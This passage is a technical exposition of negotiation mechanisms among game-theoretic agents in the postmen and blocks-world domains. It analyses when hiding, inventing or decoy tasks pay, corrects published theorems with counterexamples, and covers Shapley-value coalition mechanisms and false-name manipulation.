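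For example, suppose a road of length 1 joins every pair of places. Agent 1 has letters for two houses and agent 2 has a letter for a third, so their stand-alone costs are 3 and 2 and the combined cost is 4. If both are honest, each gets a utility of 0.5. If agent 1 invents a letter for a fourth house, the declared stand-alone costs become 4 and 2 and the declared combined cost becomes 5, so agent 2 still gets 0.5. Agent 1 makes all the deliveries with probability 7/10, at a cost of 4 because it skips the fourth house, so its expected cost is 2.8 and its utility is 0.2. The 0.3 it loses is the expected cost of agent 2's unnecessary visit to the fourth house, which costs 1 and happens with probability 3/10.

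The three-route map shows why the proof depends on concavity. The decoy for h adds more to the combined cost than to agent 1's own cost, so the declared saving falls. Agent 2 loses 1 unit, but the agents' true total saving falls by only about 0.78, so agent 1 gains about 0.22.

Because even a decoy fails in a concave domain, the table has a plain T for phantoms there, with no need for a penalty.

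### Decoys when every task has a fixed price

Pure deals give less protection against lying, since an agent gained from the phantom letter for c on a map with concave costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that an agent can't gain by inventing tasks under pure deals in a modular domain.

The proof relies on every task in a modular domain having a fixed cost. Any division that assigns each task to exactly one agent therefore saves the same total, the cost of the tasks on both lists, so the mechanism selects the division that shares this saving most evenly. If the liar keeps an invented task, its declared stand-alone cost and the declared cost of its share both rise by the same amount, so its apparent and actual utilities are equal. If the other agent gets the task, the liar appears better off than it is by the task's cost.

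On the usual star map, where agent 1 has letters for x, y and w and agent 2 has letters for y and w, honest agents expect a utility of 3 each. Suppose agent 1 invents a letter for a fourth house, v, with a round trip of 1. The mechanism now finds a deal in which agent 1 visits x and y and agent 2 visits w and v, which appears to give each agent 3. But agent 1 walks 14 units instead of the 16 it would have walked alone, so its true utility is 2.

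The published proof relies on a faulty step, that honest agents always expect equal utilities because either one deal shares the saving equally or two mirror-image deals tie. For example, if agent 1 has letters for x and y and agent 2 has a letter only for x, the best pure deal sends agent 1 to x and agent 2 to y, giving them utilities of 4 and 6. It is the only one with a positive product of utilities.

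The theorem is still true. The honest outcome is the available division closest to an equal one, so any division that would give agent 1 more must give it more than half of the saving and be less even than the honest outcome. Handing over decoys would make agent 1's share look larger still. The honest division remains available, with agent 1 keeping its own decoys, so the mechanism would choose it over the less even one.

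The proof also has to cover a decoy at an address where agent 2 has a real letter, since agent 1 can't skip that visit if the deal assigns it. The liar loses in this case, as Yagodnick and Rosenschein calculate, although it breaks even according to the 1996 proof. Suppose agent 1 has letters for x and y and agent 2 has letters for y and w. If both are honest, agent 1 visits x and w, agent 2 visits y, and each gets a utility of 2. If agent 1 also claims to have a letter for w, the mechanism tosses a coin between the honest deal and one that sends agent 1 to x and y, which gives it a utility of 0, so its expected utility falls to 1.

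### What kind of equilibrium this is

Game theorists distinguish several standards of incentive compatibility. The strictest is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, under which telling the truth is best whatever the other agents declare. Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrate it in their lecture with telephone companies whose computers bid to carry a call. Suppose the lowest bidder wins and earns the price it bid. MCI could carry the call for 18 cents a minute, but it might bid 21, expecting nobody else to go below 22, and lose the call to a rival that bids 20. If the winner instead earns the second-lowest bid, MCI can bid 18 and earn 20. Its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it earns, so it has no reason to bid anything but its true minimum, whatever its rivals do.

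Bayesian incentive compatibility, the weakest of the common standards, requires only that telling the truth is best on average, given what an agent believes about the others' private information and assuming that they are honest. Ex post incentive compatibility is stronger than this but weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It requires that telling the truth is the best reply to honest agents even for an agent that knows all their private information.

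The T entries meet the ex post standard, since Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 test allows for a fully informed liar. In most cases the theorems also imply that agent 1 does best by telling the truth even when agent 2 lies. If agent 2 hides a letter or declares a decoy, the deal and agent 1's costs under it are the same as if agent 2's false list were true, and the theorems cover every possible list. This argument assumes that agent 2 then bargains as the mechanism recommends. It doesn't cover phantoms, because agent 1's costs may change when it asks for a task that doesn't exist.

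An L means only that a fully informed agent could sometimes gain by lying. A mechanism marked L might still meet the Bayesian standard. On the ring road, for example, agent 1 has no reason to hide its letter for b if the other agent's letter is more likely to be for g than for e. The "default" decoy lie is harder to dismiss because it requires little knowledge.

The revelation principle can turn any L into a T in the sense that honesty becomes an equilibrium, but the outcomes stay the same. Suppose agents use some set of rules, and each has a strategy that is its best reply to the others' strategies. A designer can build a program that takes each agent's private information and plays that agent's strategy on its behalf. An agent has no reason to mislead the program, because the program already carries out any deception in the agent's strategy. If agents in an L cell would hide letters and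 make extra trips to deliver them, the program would hide the letters and the agents would still make the extra trips.

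## Does hiding work ever pay under all-or-nothing deals?

Theorems 20 and 24 of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 article are false, and the star map with three houses is a counterexample to both. According to Theorem 20, which is the basis for the T entries in the table's hidden column, hiding tasks never benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals if costs are subadditive. According to Theorem 24, no lie benefits an agent under these deals in concave domains, including any mixture of hidden, phantom and decoy tasks.

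### A counterexample on the star map

The round trips to houses x, y and w are 10, 4 and 2 long. Agent 1 has letters for all three, and agent 2 has letters for y and w. If both are honest, agent 1 delivers all the letters with probability 13/16, and each agent has an expected utility of 3.

If agent 1 hides its letter for y, its declared stand-alone cost falls to 12, but the declared combined cost stays at 16 because agent 2 still has a letter for y. The declared saving is 12 + 6 − 16 = 2, so each agent appears to gain 1. The formula for all-or-nothing deals now gives agent 1 a probability of (16 + 12 − 6)/32 = 11/16 of making the round.

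If agent 1 makes the round, it walks 16 units and delivers the hidden letter together with agent 2's letter for y. Otherwise it makes a private trip to y, walking 4 units. Its expected walking distance is 11/16 × 16 + 5/16 × 4 = 12.25 units, compared with 13 if it had been honest.

| | Honest | Agent 1 hides y |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stand-alone costs | 16, 6 | 12, 6 |
| Declared combined cost | 16 | 16 |
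| Probability that agent 1 does everything | 13/16 | 11/16 |
| Agent 1's actual expected cost | 13 | 12.25 |
| Agent 1's actual utility | 3 | 3.75 |
| Agent 2's actual utility | 3 | 1 |

Agent 2 loses two units by lying. Agent 1 gains 0.75 of them, and the other 1.25 is the expected cost of the second trip to y. Costs on this map are modular, and therefore also concave and subadditive, so this example refutes both theorems.

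The lie works because the agents share the drop in the declared saving. Hiding y lowers both agent 1's declared cost and the declared saving by 4, but agent 1's apparent utility falls by only 2. Agent 1 is therefore 2 units ahead before counting the cost of any private trip. That trip costs 4 and is necessary only when agent 2 makes the round, so agent 1 gains on average as long as it is still more likely than agent 2 to make the round.

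Agent 1 could also hide other letters.

| Hidden letters | Declared saving | Probability that agent 1 does everything | Agent 1's actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 13/16 | 3 |
| x | 6 | 1/2 | 3 |
| w | 4 | 3/4 | 3.5 |
| y | 2 | 11/16 | 3.75 |
| y and w | 0 | 5/8 | 3.75, if agent 2 accepts |

Hiding x makes no difference because only agent 1 has a letter for x, so that visit counts against agent 1 whoever makes the round. Hiding both y and w leaves no declared saving, so agent 2 has no reason to accept the deal. If agent 2 refuses, agent 1 gets 0.

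The gain from hiding is larger when the agents' workloads are less equal. If the round trip to x were 100 instead of 10, honest agents would still get 3 each, but agent 1 would get about 4.81 of the total saving of 6 by hiding y. It would make the round about 95% of the time, so it would rarely need the private trip.

### Where the proofs go wrong

As before, a and b are the agents' true stand-alone costs and c is their true combined cost. Agent 1 hides tasks that cost l to do privately, so it declares a stand-alone cost of a* and the declared combined cost is c*. To prove that hiding never pays, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have to show that

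c(a* − b) + l(c* + b − a*) ≥ c*(a − b).

On the star map, the left side is 16 × 6 + 4 × 10 = 136 and the right side is 16 × 10 = 160, so the inequality is false.

The proof has two cases. The first covers lies that don't lower the declared saving, and it is correct for the same reason as the proof about decoys in concave domains. Agent 2 gets at least as much as it would from an honest deal, and the true saving can't grow.

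The second case covers lies that do lower the declared saving, such as hiding y. Here Zlotkin and Rosenschein reduce the problem to showing that

c(a* − b + l) + (c* + l)(b − a) ≥ 0.

The proof then replaces c* + l with c, which is no larger by subadditivity. If b is at least a, this makes the left side smaller or leaves it unchanged, so it would be enough to prove that the new expression is not negative. But if agent 1 has the higher stand-alone cost, b − a is negative and the replacement makes the left side larger. On the star map, it changes 16 × 10 − 20 × 10 = −40 into 16 × 10 − 16 × 10 = 0, and the proof appears to succeed.

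The proof of Theorem 24 has a different gap. Zlotkin and Rosenschein correctly show that in a concave domain hiding tasks can't raise an agent's apparent utility. They then treat this apparent utility as what the liar actually gets when they compare it with the agent's honest utility. On the star map, agent 1's apparent utility falls from 3 to 1 while its actual utility rises to 3.75. The apparent figure leaves out the 4 units that agent 1 took off its declared cost and the 1.25 it expects to spend on the private trip.

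### When hiding can pay

A correct condition follows from comparing the liar's two expected costs. An honest agent 1 expects to pay (c + a − b)/2. If it lies, it does everything with probability (c* + a* − b)/(2c*), at a cost of c, and otherwise pays l for its hidden tasks. Subtracting the second expected cost from the first and collecting terms gives

gain from hiding = [(c* + l − c)(a* − b) − c*(a* + l − a)] / (2c*).

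By subadditivity, neither c* + l − c nor a* + l − a can be negative. The first is what an agent saves by combining the hidden tasks with everything on the two declared lists. The second is what agent 1 saves by combining them with the rest of its own list. The gain can therefore be positive only if a* is larger than b. **Hiding cannot pay if the liar's declared stand-alone cost is no higher than the other agent's true one.**

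Hiding tasks never raises an agent's declared cost above its true cost, so only the agent with the higher true cost can gain by hiding. If agent 2 hides its letter for y on the star map, its utility falls from 3 to 1.25.

If the agents have equal stand-alone costs, neither can gain by hiding tasks. The costs were equal in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples of hiding, the ring road of 1989 and the two stars of 1996, so these examples could not have revealed the error.

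In a modular domain the formula is much simpler. Each task has a fixed price, so agent 1 saves nothing by combining the hidden tasks with the rest of its list, and a* + l − a is 0. The combined list saves only the price of the hidden tasks that agent 2 also has. If that price is D, then

gain from hiding = D(a* − b) / (2c*).

For the letter to y, this is 4 × 6/32 = 0.75. An agent whose declared cost stays above the other's loses nothing by hiding a task, and it gains if the other agent has the same task. As with the "default" decoy lie, it doesn't need to know the other agent's list, but the two must still reach a deal. If agent 2 had a letter only for y, agent 1 would remove the whole declared saving by hiding y, and would risk the utility of 2 it could get by being honest for a possible 3.

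The formula also implies that hiding can gain an agent at most (a − b)²/(8c) in a modular domain, which would require hiding shared tasks worth half the difference between the two stand-alone costs. With stand-alone costs of 16 and 6 and a combined cost of 16, the limit is about 0.78. If agent 2's stand-alone cost were 14 instead, the limit would be about 0.03, so agents with nearly equal stand-alone costs have little to gain from hiding.

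Outside modular domains, having the higher declared cost isn't enough to make hiding worthwhile. On the forked road, visiting either house costs 12 and visiting both costs 14. Suppose agent 1 has letters for both houses and for a third on a separate road, with a round trip of 20, and agent 2 has a letter for one of the forked houses. If both agents are honest, each gets a utility of 6. If agent 1 hides the letter for the house they share, its declared cost is still higher than agent 2's, at 32 to 12, but its utility falls to about 4.53. Delivering the hidden letter adds 2 to the cost of agent 1's own round, but delivering it privately costs 12. Hiding it would be worthwhile only if the round trip on the separate road were longer than 70, because agent 1 would then seldom have to make the private trip.

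Theorem 24 can be repaired in the same way. In a concave domain, adding decoys to a list never lowers the liar's chance of having to do everything, even if the liar also hides tasks. A liar with hidden tasks always prefers a lower chance, since doing everything costs at least as much as doing the hidden tasks alone, so decoys can't improve on a hiding lie. The corrected theorem is that no combination of lies benefits the liar if its true list, without the tasks it hides, costs no more than the other agent's list.

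### The corrected cells

Three cells in the table have to change from T to L. The all-or-nothing rows should be:

| Cost function | Hidden | Phantom | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | L (was T) | T/P | L |
| Concave | L (was T) | T | T |
| Modular | L (was T) | T | T |

The proofs for phantoms and decoys don't depend on the hiding theorem, so those entries still hold. But all nine cells in the full table's hidden column are now L, so no combination of cost function and deal type in the table rules out a profitable hidden task. Penalties don't help, because the model assumes that nobody discovers a hidden task. In the carpool, for example, a parent who can't invent a child can still hide a school run. Zlotkin and Rosenschein were therefore wrong to conclude that all-or-nothing deals with a penalty are incentive-compatible in every subadditive domain without decoys.

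An agent can also gain by hiding a task in the fax domain, which has no map. Suppose agent 1 has faxes for Paris, London, Tokyo and New York, agent 2 has faxes for Paris and London, and each connection costs 1. If both are honest, agent 1 makes all the connections with probability 3/4, and each agent gets a utility of 1. If agent 1 hides its Paris fax, that probability falls to 5/8 and agent 1's utility rises to 1.125.

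Several of the researchers' other papers contain the same claims. Zlotkin and Rosenschein announced the result for concave domains in the abstract of their 1993 conference paper. *The case of the lying postman* makes the claim for trees, which include stars. The star map also conflicts with the 1989 proof that no safe lie pays under all-or-nothing deals. In the 1989 paper, no letter was in both bags, but two agents could have different letters for the same house.

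Yagodnick and Rosenschein extended both 1996 theorems to larger groups in 1998, and their proof about hiding makes the same faulty replacement. They also state that an agent never gains by hiding tasks under a rule based on the Shapley value, which credits each agent with its average contribution over every order in which the group could form. They call this theorem the "Futility of Hiding Tasks" in a short version of the paper. With two agents, the Shapley rule chooses the same all-or-nothing deal as a product-maximizing mechanism, so the star map is a counterexample to this theorem too. There seems to be no published correction, and the Hebrew University's catalogue entry for Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 article has no note about an error.

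### A lottery that removes the motive

In a modular domain, the companies could avoid the problem by using a smaller lottery. Each agent keeps the tasks that only it has declared, and a fair coin decides who does all the tasks that both have declared. On the star map, agent 1 always goes to x, and the coin decides who goes to y and w. Either agent 1 walks 16 and agent 2 walks 0, or agent 1 walks 10 and agent 2 walks 6, so each still has an expected utility of 3. Neither agent can walk further than it would have alone, as can happen under the all-or-nothing deal.

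Hiding a shared task now always lowers the liar's utility. If agent 1 hides its letter for y, it has to go to y every time instead of half the time, and its utility falls from 3 to 1. An invented task that the other agent doesn't have stays with the liar and changes nothing. If the other agent does have the invented task, the liar has an even chance of having to do it. Combining these lies doesn't help, since the work each task takes doesn't depend on the other tasks.

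Zlotkin and Rosenschein's table has no row for this lottery, which isn't a mixed deal by their definition. The lottery also depends on fixed prices. The agents on the forked road have letters for different houses, so they have no declared task in common. Each would keep its own letter, and they would miss the saving of 10 from making a single trip.

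## More than two agents

When two agents negotiate, neither can do better than an equal split by leaving the negotiation, because it would then have to work alone. In a larger group, some of the agents can leave together and make their own deal.

Yagodnick and Rosenschein illustrate this with three postmen on a star map. The round trips are 4 to house B, 4 to house C and 6 to house D. Agents 1 and 2 both have letters for B and C, and agent 3 has a letter only for D. Working alone, they would travel 8, 8 and 6. One agent could deliver everything by travelling 14, so the group saves 8. A product-maximizing mechanism gives each agent a third of this, or 2 2/3. But the whole saving comes from agents 1 and 2, who would otherwise make the same two trips. Without agent 3, they could save 4 each.

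Maximizing the product of utilities compares each agent's share only with what it would get by working alone. That is the only comparison that matters when there are two agents, but with three, the method ignores what each pair could get by working together.

Equal division is always possible with two agents, but it can be impossible with three or more. Utility comes only from avoiding work, so no agent can get more than its stand-alone cost. If the round trip to D were 2 instead of 6, the group would still save 8, but agent 3 could get at most 2. Giving agent 3 that 2 and the others 3 each would maximize the product. Yagodnick and Rosenschein's theorem that these mechanisms always divide the saving equally is therefore false for three or more agents under lotteries. Their proofs about lying under these mechanisms assume equal shares, so they cover only groups in which an equal share is no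 more than any agent's stand-alone cost.

### Dividing the saving by contribution

Game theorists call any group of agents that could make a deal a coalition. In a subadditive domain, a coalition does best by combining all its tasks into one list, so its value is the sum of its members' stand-alone costs minus the cost of the combined list. On this map, the coalition of agents 1 and 2 has a value of 8 + 8 − 8 = 8. A coalition of either of them with agent 3 has a value of 8 + 6 − 14 = 0, and all three together have a value of 8.

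The Shapley value divides the value of the full group according to what each agent adds. The agents join one at a time, and each receives the increase in the coalition's value when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
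| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 now get as much as they could get by leaving, and agent 3 gets 0 because its letter saves nobody a trip.

### Joining in a random order

In 1994, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability*, turned this calculation into a mechanism for subadditive domains.

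1. The agents agree on a random order and join the coalition one at a time.
2. Each agent becomes responsible for the extra cost that its tasks add to the combined list of the agents already in the coalition.
3. An agent's chance of having to do all the work is its extra cost divided by the cost of the full list.
4. A lottery with those chances picks one agent, which does everything.

With the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1 is responsible for 8 units, agent 2 for none and agent 3 for 6. Agent 1 makes the whole round with probability 4/7 and agent 3 with probability 3/7. Over all six orders, the average expected costs are 4, 4 and 6, which give the agents their Shapley values. Agent 3 gains nothing on average but has a 3/7 chance of walking 14 units instead of 6, so it would refuse if it were at all risk-averse.

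Every agent wants to join last, because the first to join gets 0 and, in a concave domain, an agent's contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore have all the agents help shuffle the joining order. Each agent picks a random shuffle, encrypts it and sends it to all the others. Once an agent has everyone's encrypted shuffle, it sends out the key to its own. The agents then decrypt the shuffles and apply them one after another.

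Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership* (2004), give an example in which three agents each choose a shuffle, and the shuffles are applied in turn. Agent 1's shuffle swaps 1 and 2. Agent 2's shuffle replaces 1 with 3, 2 with 1 and 3 with 2. Agent 3's shuffle replaces 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1. Starting from 1, 2, 3, the order becomes 2, 1, 3, then 1, 3, 2, and finally 2, 1, 3. If even one agent chooses its shuffle at random, all final orders are equally likely, so an honest agent is safe even if all the others conspire to make it go first.

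Conitzer and Sandholm also note that, after seeing the others' shuffles, an agent might send a different key, one that decrypts its own message into a shuffle it prefers. The encryption therefore has to be binding, meaning that nobody can open a message in two ways. The rules also have to deal with an agent that works out the final order, dislikes it and refuses to send its key.

They themselves suggest relying on the difficulty of cheating. They prove that finding the order that gives an agent the most is NP-complete, even for an agent that controls the order completely, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, notes that this protection disappears when the value of the coalition is convex, as it is for concave costs, because the agent then only needs to put itself last. Postmen on a tree have concave costs,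 so they would still need the cryptography.

### When the full group holds together

In every subadditive domain, this mechanism gives each agent an expected utility of at least 0, because no agent's extra cost can exceed its stand-alone cost. It also achieves the largest possible saving and treats agents alike if they contribute the same to every coalition. Like any other mechanism, it can't always stop some of the agents from leaving together.

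Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove with a three-agent example that sometimes no division of the savings can keep every pair from gaining by leaving. Each agent's tasks cost 4 to do alone, any two agents' tasks cost 5 together, and all three agents' tasks cost 8. These costs fit a map with three arms running out from the post office. Each arm has houses 1 and 2 units from the post office, and roads of length 1 join the outer houses to each other. Each agent has the letters for one arm. Any pair can save 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, and the full group saves 12 − 8 = 4. If no pair is to gain by leaving, each pair must get at least 3 of the group's saving. Adding up the three pairs counts every agent twice, so the group would need to save at least 9/2 = 4.5.

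With shares of (1, 1, 2), for instance, agents 1 and 2 would do better to leave and take 1.5 each. Agent 3 could then offer agent 2 a share of 2 and keep 1, which leaves agent 1 with nothing. Agent 1 could respond by proposing the full group again, with a little more for everyone. The Shapley value gives each agent 4/3, so any pair gets 8/3 in total and would gain 1/3 by leaving. On this map, the first agent to join always contributes 0, the second 3 and the third 1, so every agent would rather join second than last.

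In a concave domain, no coalition can gain by leaving. Whatever order the agents join in, each member of a coalition adds no more to the cost than it would if only the coalition members ahead of it had joined, because the existing list includes all of their tasks. Together, the members therefore add no more than the cost of their own combined list, which is what they would bear if they left. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the average over all orders. Shapley proved the general result in 1971, and Yagodnick and Rosenschein give a version for task-oriented domains.

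### The cost of calculating shares

To calculate its Shapley value directly, an agent has to consider every possible coalition. With 20 agents there are more than a million, and for each one the agent may have to find a shortest round trip. The random order avoids most of this work, since the group needs the costs of only 20 combined lists. The drawback is that what an agent actually gets depends on its place in the order.

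Conitzer and Sandholm show that the Shapley value is quick to calculate when a coalition's value is a sum over separate issues that each concern only a few agents. An agent's Shapley value is then the sum of its Shapley values for the separate issues, and an issue that concerns three agents has only eight coalitions to consider. They also prove that finding out whether some coalition could gain by leaving is NP-complete, even in this setting. They see this difficulty as a source of stability, since agents may fail to notice that they could do better elsewhere.

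On a star map, every house is a separate issue, and the agents that have letters for it share the cost of the trip equally. On the map with houses B, C and D, agents 1 and 2 each bear half the cost of the trips to B and C, and agent 3 bears the full cost of the trip to D. This gives the expected costs of 4, 4 and 6 without listing any orders.

### Lies about tasks in a group

Yagodnick and Rosenschein combined this mechanism with a simultaneous announcement of task lists and worked out which lies could benefit an agent. Their table has the same entries as the all-or-nothing rows of the two-agent table. It needs the same corrections, because with two agents this mechanism chooses the same deal as a product-maximizing mechanism.

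| Cost function | Hidden | Phantom | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | L (was T) | T/P | L |
| Concave | L (was T) | T | T |
| Modular | L (was T) | T | T |

Their proof that hiding tasks never benefits an agent has the same kind of mistake as the two-agent proof. Let c be the true cost of everyone's tasks together, c* the declared cost, l the cost of doing the hidden tasks privately, and x the liar's expected cost if it is honest. One step has to show that a sum containing the term −(c* + l)x is not negative. The proof replaces c* + l with c, which is no larger, so the new sum is at least as large as the original, and showing that the new sum isn't negative doesn't show that the original isn't. Unlike in the two-agent proof, the replacement is never valid here. On the star map with round trips of 10, 4 and 2, the sum is −20 before the replacement and 32 after it.

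The mistake matters in larger groups too. In a three-agent version of the same star map, agent 1 has letters for x, y and w, and agents 2 and 3 each have letters for y and w. If everyone is honest, agent 1 is responsible for all of x and a third of y and w, which comes to 12 units, so it makes the 16-unit round with probability 3/4. If it hides its letter for w, its share falls by 2/3 of a unit, but it has a 7/24 chance of having to make a private 2-unit trip to deliver that letter. The private trip adds 7/12 of a unit to its expected travel, so lying saves it 1/12 of a unit overall.

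This gain is small. On modular maps, if k agents, including the liar, have a letter for the same house, hiding that letter benefits the liar only if its chance of doing all the work after the lie is still more than (k − 1)/k. This threshold is 1/2 for two such agents and 2/3 for three. Three agents have a letter for y on this map, and hiding it leaves agent 1 with a chance of exactly 2/3, so it gains nothing. Only one agent in a group can have more than half the work, so at most one can gain by hiding a single letter.

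Equal division gives much less protection. With n agents on a modular map, an agent gains by hiding a letter that someone else also has whenever its chance of doing all the work stays above 1/n, as long as nobody's share reaches its limit. In the example, honest agents get 4 each under either rule. If agent 1 hides its letter for y under equal division, its chance of making the round drops from 3/4 to 7/12, and its expected cost falls from 12 to 11.

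The other entries are correct. An agent that invents a phantom task always risks discovery, because any other agent that has work to do is sometimes first in the order. When it is first, it is responsible for its whole stand-alone cost, so it has some chance of drawing the full list and asking for the missing letter.

Decoys fail in concave domains for nearly the same reason as with two agents. When agent 1 lengthens its list, the agents that join after it add no more to the cost than before, and often less, so none of their expected costs goes up. The agents together must still do all the real tasks, so agent 1's own expected cost can't go down. Yagodnick and Rosenschein show that the whole domain need not be concave, as long as an extra task in the encounter at hand never adds more to the cost of everyone's combined list than to that of any coalition that includes the liar. Their further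 theorem, that no combination of lies helps the liar in a concave domain, relies on the faulty proof about hiding, so it fails too.

### Decoys that require more knowledge

In subadditive domains that aren't concave, an agent can still gain by declaring a decoy task. Yagodnick and Rosenschein use the map with three routes from the post office to d. Agent 1 has letters for d and e, agent 2 for b and c, and agent 3 for f and g. Their stand-alone costs are 6, 4 and 4, and one trip of 7 units would deliver all the letters. Under the Shapley mechanism, an honest agent 1 makes that trip with probability 17/42, for an expected cost of 2.83. If it invents a letter for h, which it passes on its way home, the declared cost of the full list rises to 9. Its probability of making the trip falls to 7/18 and its expected cost to 2.72. Agent 1 gains more from the same lie under equal division, 0.30 instead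 of 0.11.

If agent 1 also invents a letter for f, its expected cost rises to 2.98, which is worse than telling the truth. The second decoy raises the cost of combining agent 1's list with agent 2's, so agent 1 has to do more of the work.

Under equal division, agent 1 only needs to know that its stand-alone cost is above the average of the others' costs to lie safely. Decoys along its own route may then help it and never hurt it, as with two agents. Yagodnick and Rosenschein found no such simple rule for the Shapley mechanism. In one of their examples, agent 1 has the highest stand-alone cost, 9 against 8 and 8, and still loses from a decoy. Agent 1's list costs 11.5 when combined with either of the other lists. The other two lists cost 14 when combined, and so do all three. An invented letter that raises the combined cost of all three lists to 18 raises agent 1's expected cost from 4.17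 to 4.28. Under equal division, the same decoy would have lowered its cost from 5.33 to 5.19.

They give a condition for when a lie like this one, which changes only the cost of the full list, helps the liar. It is a long comparison of coalition costs, but it reduces to whether the liar's chance of doing all the work is above 1/n. Raising the cost of the full list moves everyone's chance towards 1/n, which helps an agent above that figure and hurts one below it. Agent 1 started above 1/3 in the first example, at 0.40, and below it in the second, at 0.30. To know whether its chance is above or below 1/3, an agent has to know how the others' lists combine as well as how much they cost.

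### One agent posing as several

In a group, an agent can register under more than one name, which it can't do when negotiating with a single known opponent. Suppose only agents 1 and 2 are present on the map with B, C and D, and both have letters for B and C. Cooperating saves them 8 in total, and each gets 4. If agent 2 instead enters as two agents, one with the letter for B and the other with the letter for C, there appear to be three agents, with stand-alone costs of 8, 4 and 4. The total saving is still 8, so equal division gives each apparent agent 2 2/3. Agent 2 collects two of these shares, and its real expected cost falls from 4 to 2 2/3.

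The Shapley mechanism prevents this on a star map, because agent 1 and one of the two names share the cost of each house equally, so agent 2 is still responsible for 4. But it encourages agents to merge. If three agents all have letters for B and C, each is responsible for 2 2/3. If two of them pool their letters and pose as one agent, together they are responsible for 4 instead of 5 1/3.

In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (2005), Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues studied these manipulations for agents that contribute skills or resources instead of tasks. Suppose a project worth 1 needs three skills. Agent 1 has one of them and agent 2 has the other two. Neither can complete the project alone, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If agent 2 enters under two names with one skill each, all three names are equally necessary and get 1/3 each, so agent 2 gets 2/3 in total. The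 example proves that no rule can distribute the whole value, give equal shares to agents that contribute the same, and leave nobody with a reason to use false names.

One remedy is to divide the payoff among skills instead of agents. The name a skill is listed under then makes no difference, so neither splitting nor merging helps. But an agent might now gain by hiding a skill. Suppose the project needs skill a and either b or c, and agent 2 has both b and c. The Shapley values of the three skills are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so agent 2 gets 1/3. If it hides c, then a and b appear equally necessary and agent 2 gets 1/2.

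Yokoo and colleagues therefore propose the anonymity-proof core. A rule in this core sets the payment to each skill for every set of skills that agents might declare. It pays out the whole value, never gives a group of skills less than they could produce on their own, and never rewards an agent for hiding a skill. In the example, such a rule has to give everything to skill a. When all three skills are present, a can produce the full value with either b or c, so b and c must get nothing. If b got anything when c was missing, agent 2 would hide c. For some projects no rule meets all the conditions, and Yokoo and colleagues then relax the condition on what groups could produce on their own. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006) gives a rule that exists for every project and belongs to the anonymity-proof core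 whenever that core isn't empty.

*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) looks for a gentler rule, but it has to give up some properties of the original Shapley value because, as it proves, no rule can at once pay out the whole value, pay nothing for a useless skill and never reward hiding skills. Suppose there are four skills, and that a with b, c with d, or any three or more skills produce a value of 1. When only a, b and d are present, d is useless, so a and b must share the whole 1. An agent with a, b and c could hide c and collect that 1, so when all four skills are present, these three must together get at least 1. The same argument applies to every set of three skills. Adding the four requirements counts each skill three times, so the total payment would have to be at least 4/3, but only 1 is available.

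Their solution calculates Shapley values once, for all possible skills together, and then divides the value among the declared skills in those proportions. In the example where agent 2 has both b and c, the proportions are 4 : 1 : 1. Agent 2 gets 1/3 if it declares both skills and only 1/5 if it hides c. The solution also takes far less computation than a rule in the anonymity-proof core, which needs a separate division for every set of skills the agents might declare.

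These rules don't carry over directly to the postmen. They assume that an agent can't claim a skill it lacks, because the others would find out when they asked the agent to use it. But a postman can claim a letter it doesn't have and then write one to avoid being found out.

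## Domains where goals can conflict

When two postmen fail to agree, each delivers its own letters, just as it would have done alone. Agents that share a limited resource can't fall back on working alone, because one agent can use up what the other needs. *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1990) studies encounters in which the negotiation set may be empty. Zlotkin and Rosenschein later sorted these encounters into two wider classes of domain.

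### From tasks to states

A state-oriented domain consists of the possible states of the world, the agents, and the joint plans that move the world from one state to another. Each plan gives every agent a role with a cost. An agent's goal is a set of states, all equally acceptable to it. Its stand-alone cost is the lowest cost at which it could reach one of these states if it were alone in the world.

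In domains where goals can conflict, an agent's actions can have side effects that hinder or help another agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a couple with one car who both have to get to work. Either could drive straight there if the other did not exist, but as a couple, one of them has to make a detour or take a taxi. At the weekend, the husband wants the garage empty for carpentry and the wife wants to drive to a baseball game, so her trip clears the garage for him without extra effort.

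Every task-oriented domain is a state-oriented domain with no side effects. A state can record which of each agent's tasks are finished, and an agent's goal is then the set of states in which all its tasks are finished.

In a worth-oriented domain, each agent gives every state a value, so it can settle for a state that gives it only part of what it wants. A state-oriented domain is the special case in which each agent gives all its goal states the same value and every other state 0.

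Stand-alone cost is a poor baseline for utility when other agents can get in the way, because agents using it would refuse every deal that cost them more than achieving their goals alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein replace it with the worth of the goal, which is the highest cost an agent would accept to achieve it. An agent's utility from a deal that achieves its goal is this worth minus the agent's expected cost.

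### Four kinds of encounter

The slotted blocks world is a table with a fixed number of slots that can each hold a stack of blocks. Picking up or putting down a block costs 1, and an agent can hold only one block at a time. In each encounter below, a white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2.

| Encounter | Other blocks | Agent 1 wants | Agent 2 wants | Costs alone | Costs together |
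|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | none | white alone in slot 2 | black alone in slot 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Compromise | two grey blocks in slot 3 | white in slot 2, not touching the table | black in slot 1, not touching the table | 2, 2 | 2 and 6, in either order |
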